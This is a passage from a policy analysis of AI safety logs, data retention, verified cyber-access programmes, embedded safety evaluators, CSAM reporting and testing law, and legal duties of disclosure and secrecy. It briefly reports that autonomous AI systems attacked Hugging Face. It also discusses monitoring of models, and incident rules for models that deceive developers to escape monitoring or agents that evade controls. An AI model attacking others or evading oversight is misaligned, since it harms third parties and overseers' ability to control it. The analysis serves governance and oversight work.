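| Red Team Access | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

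Individuals must have a government photo ID ready and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and every applicant describes its security work. A penetration-testing firm needs further proof, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without these can show, among other things, two certified testers and a client reference or redacted test report from the past year. Anthropic works with the US government to review applicants for Specialized Access.

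An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that, besides identity, the company considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A genuine security firm may therefore fail verification because of where it operates or whom it works for.

OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that it began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and that OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check like those banks use. Since September 1, they have also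 needed a passkey tied to a physical device, which a fake login page cannot capture. Members without one return to ordinary access.

The strict login rules make sense because an account with relaxed safeguards is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. Anthropic also requires multi-factor authentication even for Defense Access, and it requires background checks for Red Team Access.

### A retention rule for firms that promised none

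Suppose the insurer hires a security firm to try to break into its claims system. The firm has promised that its AI supplier will store nothing. During the test, the firm's agent sends Claude the passwords it has found and the flaws the insurer has not yet repaired. Anthropic's programme requires data retention, so unless the firm has an exemption, Anthropic would keep a record of working attacks on the insurer in a safety log until it deleted them. Such a record is some of the most dangerous material a provider could leak.

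Anthropic has a strong reason to retain data here too. Once it relaxes the blocks, monitoring is one of the few controls left, and an identity check does not show what an approved tester does afterwards. A dishonest employee, or someone who stole the firm's credentials, could attack companies that never agreed to a test.

The company has gradually accommodated customers with ZDR. One application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded them and referred them to a sales representative. According to the help page for the single-tier programme, they could set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. Since October, organisations with a retention exemption for the Fable or Mythos models have also been able to use the programme under ZDR, but only for internal work.

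That ZDR exemption helps a bank that tests its own systems but does little for the security firm, because it covers only internal use and Anthropic counts work for clients as external use. Anthropic also approves each service separately. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Without the exemption, the firm has to tell the insurer about the retention and get its agreement, or use the ordinary model and accept more blocks. The agreement should also mention that Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for much longer than thirty days.

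The programme requires human review of safety flags by default, which Anthropic says Amazon Bedrock does not yet support. For now, only Bedrock customers with a retention exemption can join, so a company willing to share its data has to use another route.

OpenAI's answers to common questions, written when GPT-5.5 was current, say that Trusted Access does not include zero data retention (ZDR) and tell customers to discuss retention with their contact at the company. Members may test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, but may not extend their access to customers or use it in "customer-facing workflows". A paid test for the insurer could count as either authorised testing or a prohibited customer-facing use, so the firm should get OpenAI's answer in writing before it starts.

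EFS would suit security firms well once Anthropic opens it to them for client work. The log would sit in the firm's own cloud, and the firm already knows about the insurer's security flaws because it found them. No new company would store details of the flaws, though Anthropic's software would still analyse them.

### Evaluators and the rule of least privilege

Security teams try to give each person only the access their job requires, a principle known as least privilege. This principle is hard to apply to outside safety evaluators, who look for problems the company has overlooked and cannot say in advance which files they will need.

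The case for broad access became stronger after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in the summer of 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that risk also depends on a company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An evaluator cannot check that by sending prompts from outside. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

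Security teams can point to security incidents at evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. OpenAI also reported that the evaluation firm Irregular had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The test's fictional target shared its name with a real website, which a model then broke into. No lab secrets leaked in any of these incidents, but they are good arguments for keeping sensitive tests on the lab's own equipment.

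The issue became more bitter when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) mentions reports that some of the information may have gone to an outside AI-safety organisation. The three had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In an open letter, they disputed the dismissals and warned of a chilling effect on staff (Dent, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way, employees with safety concerns now have more reason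 to want an approved way of talking to evaluators.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On November 16, OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a secure on-site environment, a dispute procedure, and disclosure periods before publication, with details that vary by organisation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December.

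Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Its published terms show how OpenAI limits the risk at each stage:

1. OpenAI screens and approves the staff, then supplies the devices and workspace. Transluce takes no payment.
2. The team gets a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their unedited reasoning and selected tests and records. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
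3. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control and can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions.
4. Disagreements go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee receives the full report.

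These terms are better than some earlier ones. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

Apollo Research also agreed to publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This prevents a misunderstood remark from being published as a finding, but it also lets OpenAI hold back an accurate one. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason to confirm but doesn't make the fact public if it refuses.

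Critics think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

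OpenAI has a fair case for not letting evaluators search its Slack, which would also contain business plans and staff members' private affairs. But without that access, evaluators depend on the company to tell them which conversations matter. OpenAI could run searches that the evaluators choose, then show them the results and the number of messages it removed.

The limits on contact with staff are harder to justify, because an employee who wants to report a weakness in the company's monitoring may not want the company to hear about the conversation first.

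In September, OpenAI's principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before findings become public, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Software researchers commonly give vendors such a period. It works well for a flaw that a patch can remove, but less well when an evaluator concludes that a company's monitoring is inadequate, because fixing the monitoring may take months while the model remains in use.

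Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public must rely on the board committee to act on those results. Apollo's argument for embedded evaluators is based largely on the danger of such models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

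### Who gets the unredacted text

Labs also have to decide how much to reveal about their own safeguards. Anthropic removes parts of the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. It gives the full text to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of its directors.

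A strict least-privilege rule would let far fewer people see the full text, because each reader's account is one more that an attacker could take over. The safety benefit of wide circulation probably justifies that risk. Employees who know the full text can notice if the public version is misleading, and directors can ask why the company has missed a goal that outsiders have never seen. Outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients, although METR's access may give its team the same text.

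Readers of the public version cannot tell whether a particular gap is there for security or business reasons. The difference matters because a company can safely describe a weakness once it has fixed it, while a trade secret may stay valuable for years. Anthropic could label each redaction as security or business and let an evaluator check the labels. Such a rule would fit well in the proposal Anthropic plans to publish by December 15 on how governments can support deeper access for evaluators and protect their independence.

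### Stolen credentials as common ground

Security and safety teams both want to know when someone else is using their company's key. The thief who took METR's key spent METR's credit, but could also have used the models to attack other people. Even without prompts, usage records can alert both teams to a careless thief.

Short-lived credentials reduce the problem further. Anthropic requires members with Defense Access to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will stop accepting static or long-lived keys from them. It recommends that programs prove their identity to receive a temporary credential instead of storing a permanent one. If a company did the same with its other passwords and keys, most of those in a stolen thirty-day log would already have expired. Criminals like those who used one company's AI key for three weeks would also have had to steal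 a new key every few days, giving the company more chances to catch them.

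## Court orders, reporting duties and professional secrecy

A court order can override what a company has agreed with its customers, staff and security team about how long to keep a safety log. Laws can also require a provider to report some of what it finds, or forbid its staff to read the log at all. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules before AI models existed, with e-mail services, hospitals, law firms and banks in mind.

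### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025, the federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Days later the court refused to narrow the order, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, wanted to know whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. That was a reasonable suspicion, since someone who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might well delete the conversation.

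OpenAI normally removes deleted chats and old API content within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains how the order affected each service:

| Service | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | OpenAI had to keep chats that users deleted |
| API without zero data retention (ZDR) | OpenAI had to keep content past the usual 30 days |
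| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Exempt |
| API with ZDR | None, because OpenAI had stored nothing |

The court clarified at a hearing on May 27 that the order did not cover Enterprise customers. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) did not need an exemption. Small businesses on the Team plan had neither the exemption nor ZDR, although their chats could be just as confidential as a large company's.

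OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, by agreement between the parties. It still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts. In October, OpenAI wrote that it was holding the data from April to September in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. A user who deleted a chat in May 2025 and expected it to be gone by the end of June was therefore mistaken, though OpenAI's privacy policy had always made an exception for legal duties.

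### Twenty million conversations

The parties also disagreed about which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers accepted a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed, and reserved the right to ask for more. In October 2025 OpenAI offered instead to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI on November 7 to produce the whole sample, because a complete analysis also needed conversations that seemed irrelevant. These could help show, for example, how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles.

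Wang refused to reconsider in December. She found that OpenAI had not shown how the order endangered users' privacy, given the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting what the publishers could do with the data (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decisions on January 5, 2026 (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). By then, the publishers were also seeking sanctions and potentially millions of deleted chats (Belanger, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, 2026).

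The protective order probably protects users more than the removal of names does. Even if OpenAI's software removed every identifying detail from 99.9% of the 20 million conversations, 20,000 would still contain something that identified a person. Under the order, the publishers' lawyers and experts may see those conversations but may not publish them or use them outside the lawsuit.

### Safety logs as evidence

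A court could apply the same reasoning to a safety log, although OpenAI had not collected these chats as one. In American civil cases, a party can demand relevant documents in the other side's "possession, custody, or control" if the request is proportionate. A provider's promise to use a log only for safety binds the provider, but a judge can still order it to hand the log over. Every log a company keeps for safety is therefore potential evidence, including in disputes unrelated to safety. For example, a former employee who sues the insurer could ask for its agents' logs to show how managers discussed her dismissal.

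When a customer such as the insurer keeps the log in its own cloud, someone suing the insurer has to demand the log from it rather than from the provider. The insurer can object that the material is privileged or irrelevant. A provider that received the demand would know much less about the documents and have less reason to contest it. Someone suing Anthropic might argue that Anthropic controls the log because its software can read it. Anthropic could answer that the customer can withdraw the key at any time, and it is unclear which argument would win.

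Zero data retention (ZDR) gives stronger but incomplete protection. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered the file-sharing site TorrentSpy to start preserving user data that had existed only briefly in its servers' working memory. A judge could in principle make a similar order against an AI provider. The provider may also hold classifier scores and safety signals for ZDR customers, which a litigant could request.

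American courts can punish a company for deleting its log when a lawsuit looks likely, because parties must preserve relevant records once they reasonably expect litigation. A short retention period is much easier to defend if the company adopted it earlier, for ordinary reasons, and applied it consistently. The company may also need the log to defend itself, for example if a claimant alleges that its agent rejected claims without human approval.

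### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Section 2258A of the U.S. federal criminal code (U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, 2022) requires a provider that has actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to report it as soon as reasonably possible. The report goes to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. A provider may also report signs that someone is planning a CSAM offence, but does not have to.

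Under the same section, providers need not monitor their users or search for this material. A provider that scanned nothing would rarely have anything to report, so the legal exception to ZDR depends largely on the provider's own decision to scan. However, hardly anyone in the dispute over retention wants providers to stop scanning images for child abuse.

Scanners make mistakes, so OpenAI keeps flagged images for a person to check, even under zero data retention (ZDR). Suppose a children's hospital with ZDR sends a clinical photograph of a rash and the scanner flags it. OpenAI may then store the photograph and show it to a reviewer, although the hospital had a good reason to send it and a promise that OpenAI would keep nothing.

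Human review also helps the police. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California held that investigators needed a warrant to open files Google had reported after an automated match, because no Google employee had looked at them first. Other appeals courts have been more lenient.

A provider that files a report must preserve its contents. U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) raised the preservation period from 90 days to one year and allowed providers to keep the material longer to help prevent exploitation. It also extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and enticement. For a provider with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum fine for a first wilful failure to report is now $850,000.

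The duty to preserve covers other reasonably accessible files that may provide context, so innocent parts of a conversation can end up in the preserved record. The provider must store the whole record securely and limit employees' access to what the duty requires. No comparable American statute sets out why ordinary misuse logs are kept, for how long, and who may read them.

Providers largely decide how much context to include. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends sending enough of a chat to make its meaning clear, while leaving out unnecessary personal data. It also advises providers to say whether an image appears to be AI-generated, which can help investigators decide whether they are looking for a real child in danger.

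When someone uses another company's app to request or upload such material, OpenAI notifies the app's developer and gives it a chance to ban the user, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). If the developer repeatedly fails to act, OpenAI bans the developer.

### Tests that would break the law

Laws against CSAM also make it difficult to find out whether a model can produce it. Developers usually test safeguards by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. OpenAI writes that red teaming with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, is illegal in the United States. If a tester asks an image model for an illegal picture and the model produces it, the tester has created that picture.

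Developers can still remove abuse images from training data, check each output with a classifier and test the model on related but legal requests. None of this directly measures how often the safeguards fail. While steering the UK's Crime and Policing Bill through the House of Lords, Hanson (2025) warned in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that developers could neither identify failures nor verify that a fix had worked.

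The UK has chosen to authorise particular testers. Hanson told the Lords that the government would make regulations, which Parliament must approve, and then authorise people to test under strict conditions (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). They would have a defence if a test produced an illegal image. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

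The bill became law on April 29, 2026. It also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an image generator designed or adapted to produce child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Authorised organisations could possess such generators for testing, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). But the Act only gives ministers the power to set up the testing scheme, so a company that began testing in reliance on the Act alone would still risk prosecution. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act* notes that the first commencement regulations left parts of the Act to be brought into force later.

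Authorised testing creates its own retention problem because a record of failed safeguards would be a collection of illegal images. Engineers need to know which prompts got past the safeguards but rarely need the images. A sensible condition would require testers to keep the prompt, the model version and a hash of the image, and to destroy the image once a second tester had confirmed the result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has developed a safety protocol for this area with Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit.

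In April 2026 OpenAI asked American states to protect good-faith detection, reporting and red teaming, and the federal government to allow image-based tests in cooperation with the Department of Justice. The proposed safe harbour excludes negligent and reckless conduct, but it would also shield OpenAI from liability, which is a reason to read the proposal critically. The British approach is slower, but it lets the government decide who may create such images and check how they handle them.

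### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI had no comparable duty to warn the police about an 18-year-old who, according to Canadian police, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). She then killed herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. She had described scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen employees reviewed the posts (Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, 2026).

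Some of the reviewers wanted to contact the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical article by the American law firm Edelson. The company banned the ChatGPT account. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

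In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the company had not told the police because it had not found "credible and imminent planning", which its rules then required. OpenAI has since made the rules more flexible. Reviewers now consider that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence even without having discussed the target, means and timing in a chat, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules.

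The letter also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return failed to detect her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. OpenAI promised to improve that system, review the thresholds its software uses to detect potential violence and set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.

Keeping more records would probably not have changed the decision in June 2025, because the reviewers had the posts and disagreed about what to do. The second account is better evidence for keeping records, because a provider can recognise a returning user only if it has kept some information about the first account. This information could be a payment card or device identifier rather than the conversations.

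### How soon to call the police

OpenAI says the new rules would have caught this case, but its letter gives no figures on how many harmless people they would also report. People who want a lower threshold tend to worry about missed threats, while those who oppose one tend to worry about harmless people being reported.

| Issue | For a lower threshold | Against a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake | A missed warning can cost lives | An unannounced police visit can frighten or endanger someone who was only venting or writing fiction |
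| Who can judge | Police may know about weapons or earlier incidents that the provider cannot see | Police have limited time, and weak reports may bury urgent ones |
| Effect on the user | A ban alone leaves a dangerous person free to open another account | People in distress may stop seeking help or move to a model that nobody monitors |
| Privacy | A short report can leave out most of the conversation | Once a report is in a police file, the provider cannot withdraw it |

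According to Edelson, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that reporting users too often could distress a young person if police arrived unannounced.

A hypothetical calculation illustrates the tradeoff between the two sides. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 accounts a year that mention violence, and five of the users later attack someone. A strict rule reports 100 accounts, including two of the five. A looser rule reports 3,000, including four. The looser rule identifies two more attackers but produces 2,900 more reports, or 1,450 for each additional attacker. That may be acceptable if each report leads to a check of police records and a phone call, but much less so if each one sends armed officers to a home.

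A lower reporting threshold therefore makes most sense where the police have a specialised unit that can respond in stages. Providers could help by stating how confident they are and which facts they have not verified. They should also publish how many accounts they report and, where the police share it, how many reports proved useful.

The law may limit what a provider can report to the authorities. American communications law, to the extent that it applies to chatbots, lets a provider voluntarily disclose the content of messages when it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. A policy of reporting every violent fantasy would be hard to justify under that exception. Van Dort argues for a legal framework for reports to the authorities, so that employees would at least not have to invent the standard themselves.

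When a business customer's monitoring is private, as under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, a dozen OpenAI employees could not read the posts and debate them. The customer's staff would have to decide whether to call the police, probably without a psychologist to consult. But they may know the person, and a manager or company doctor can sometimes find out quickly whether the danger is real.

### Safety incidents and confidential evidence

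SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, also requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

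An incident report under California's SB 53 needs little confidential material. It must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain-language description and whether the developer was using the model internally. California exempts these reports from its public-records law. A developer can usually describe how an agent evaded a control without naming the customer or attaching a transcript.

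Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice for these models sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the initial report, depending on the harm. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider immediately of a serious incident. The article exempts sensitive operational data held by the police, but has no such exemption for law firms or banks.

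Investigating an incident is harder than filling in the report form. Suppose an insurer's AI agent breaks into another company's system and the only transcript is in the insurer's cloud. Anthropic might have an alert but not the transcript, and could reasonably be unsure whether it had "discovered" an incident yet. The contract should require the customer to investigate severe alerts within a few days and send the provider a redacted account. Otherwise, the provider could meet its reporting deadline only by filing a report with very little information.

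Companies also worry that a candid report will help someone sue them. Many have lawyers commission the investigation, hoping that legal privilege will keep the findings out of court. But in 2020 a federal court in Virginia made Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. SB 53's exemption from public-records requests does not clearly prevent a litigant from asking the developer for its copy. A company can reduce the risk by separating the facts, which it has to report, from its lawyers' advice about them.

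### When a human reviewer is the breach

Professional secrecy rules often let a hospital, law firm or bank store information with an outside supplier under suitable safeguards. They are less likely to allow the supplier's employees to read it, so the newer monitoring systems leave any reading by people to the customer.

Under HIPAA, a supplier that handles patient data for a hospital must sign a business associate agreement (BAA), which limits how it may use the data. The rules count impermissible access as a breach, so if an employee of the AI provider opens a patient's conversation for a purpose the agreement does not allow, that may be a breach even if the data never leave the provider. The hospital might then have to notify the patient. Honest mistakes by staff acting within their authority are exempt.

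A review for misuse is not automatically a breach. An agreement may let the supplier use patient data for its own "proper management and administration", which arguably includes stopping criminals from using the service. Studying a patient's conversation to improve jailbreak detection for other customers is harder to justify under that wording. Even a permitted reviewer should generally see no more than the task requires, so a tool that opens the whole conversation when one paragraph triggered the alert could reveal too much.

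### How health customers get covered models

Anthropic offers its covered models to health customers under the ordinary thirty-day rule, as long as they use a product set up for patient data. The table simplifies the options in Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office tasks.

| Set-up | Does the BAA cover it? | Can it use covered models? |
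|---|---|---|
| HIPAA-ready API | Yes | Yes |
| Chat on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code and Cowork on employees' own machines, with the HIPAA configuration | Yes | Yes |
| Regular API or Claude Code, with ZDR | Yes | Only with Anthropic's express authorisation |
| Regular API or Claude Code, with standard retention and no HIPAA configuration | No | Yes |

The last set-up, standard retention with no HIPAA configuration, is the most dangerous for a hospital because the model answers but the agreement does not protect any patient data in the request. An account with ZDR normally gets an error when it sends a request to a covered model, which alerts the user. A developer who switched off ZDR to get a better model could move patient records outside the agreement without noticing.

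A hospital that had relied on ZDR for Claude Code can switch to the HIPAA configuration, which lets its programmers use covered models under Anthropic's agreement, but Anthropic then stores their requests. A single API organisation cannot combine HIPAA readiness with ZDR, so a hospital that wants both needs separate organisations. The agreement does not cover Claude bought through another company's cloud, where the hospital has to rely on the cloud provider's terms.

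### Lawyers and their clients

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers almost everything the lawyer learns while representing a client. Legal privilege is a separate, narrower protection that lets the client keep certain communications with the lawyer out of court. A leak to an AI provider might breach the duty of confidentiality, and the other side in a lawsuit might argue that it had also destroyed the privilege.

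An American court has treated an AI provider's privacy terms as relevant to privilege. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could use documents that a fraud defendant, Bradley Heppner, had prepared with Claude while planning his defence. Rakoff noted that Claude was not a lawyer and that Heppner had not used it at his lawyers' direction. He also said Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect users' prompts and disclose data to others, including the authorities.

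A law firm with a business contract is in a better position, because courts generally accept that lawyers need outside help, such as translators and document-storage companies. But a misuse reviewer reads the document to protect the provider and the public, not to help the lawyer as a translator does. An opponent could therefore argue that the firm had shown the document to an outsider. The firm could reply that it disclosed the text only under strict confidentiality and only because the service required it. Either zero data retention (ZDR) or monitoring without human access lets the firm avoid most of this argument.

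Section 203 of the German criminal code punishes doctors, lawyers and the staff of private health, accident and life insurers who disclose secrets entrusted to them. Since 2017 it has allowed them to share secrets with outside service providers as far as this is necessary to use the service, provided they bind those providers to secrecy. An accident insurer that sent a claimant's medical report to an AI model could argue that the provider's misuse review is necessary because no provider will sell the model without it. That argument is weaker if a competing model, or another version of the same service, does not need human reviewers.

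### Bank secrets

When an American bank suspects money laundering, it files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury. Federal rules forbid the bank and its agents to disclose the report or anything that would reveal its existence, with narrow exceptions. Even the bank's own security staff may not be entitled to read it. If an analyst asks an AI model to summarise a customer's transfers for such a report, the request could trigger a misuse alert because it describes in detail how someone launders money. A reviewer at the model provider who opened the request would then learn that the report exists.

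Swiss law also protects ordinary customer relationships. Under Article 47 of the Banking Act, people who work for a bank or act on its behalf can be imprisoned for up to three years for deliberately revealing a customer's secrets. A Swiss bank that let a foreign provider review flagged prompts would need to show that the customer had consented or that only people allowed to know the secret would see it. Removing customers' names before sending the prompts is safer, although an unusual transaction may still identify a well-known customer.

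Even when the bank reviews its own alerts, it has to choose who reads them, because an analyst in the general security team may have no right to see a suspicious activity report or the plans for an unannounced merger. The alert should therefore identify the department but not the subject, so that the bank can send it to someone already cleared for that work. A small bank may have only one such person, and it needs a different reviewer if that person made the request that triggered the alert.
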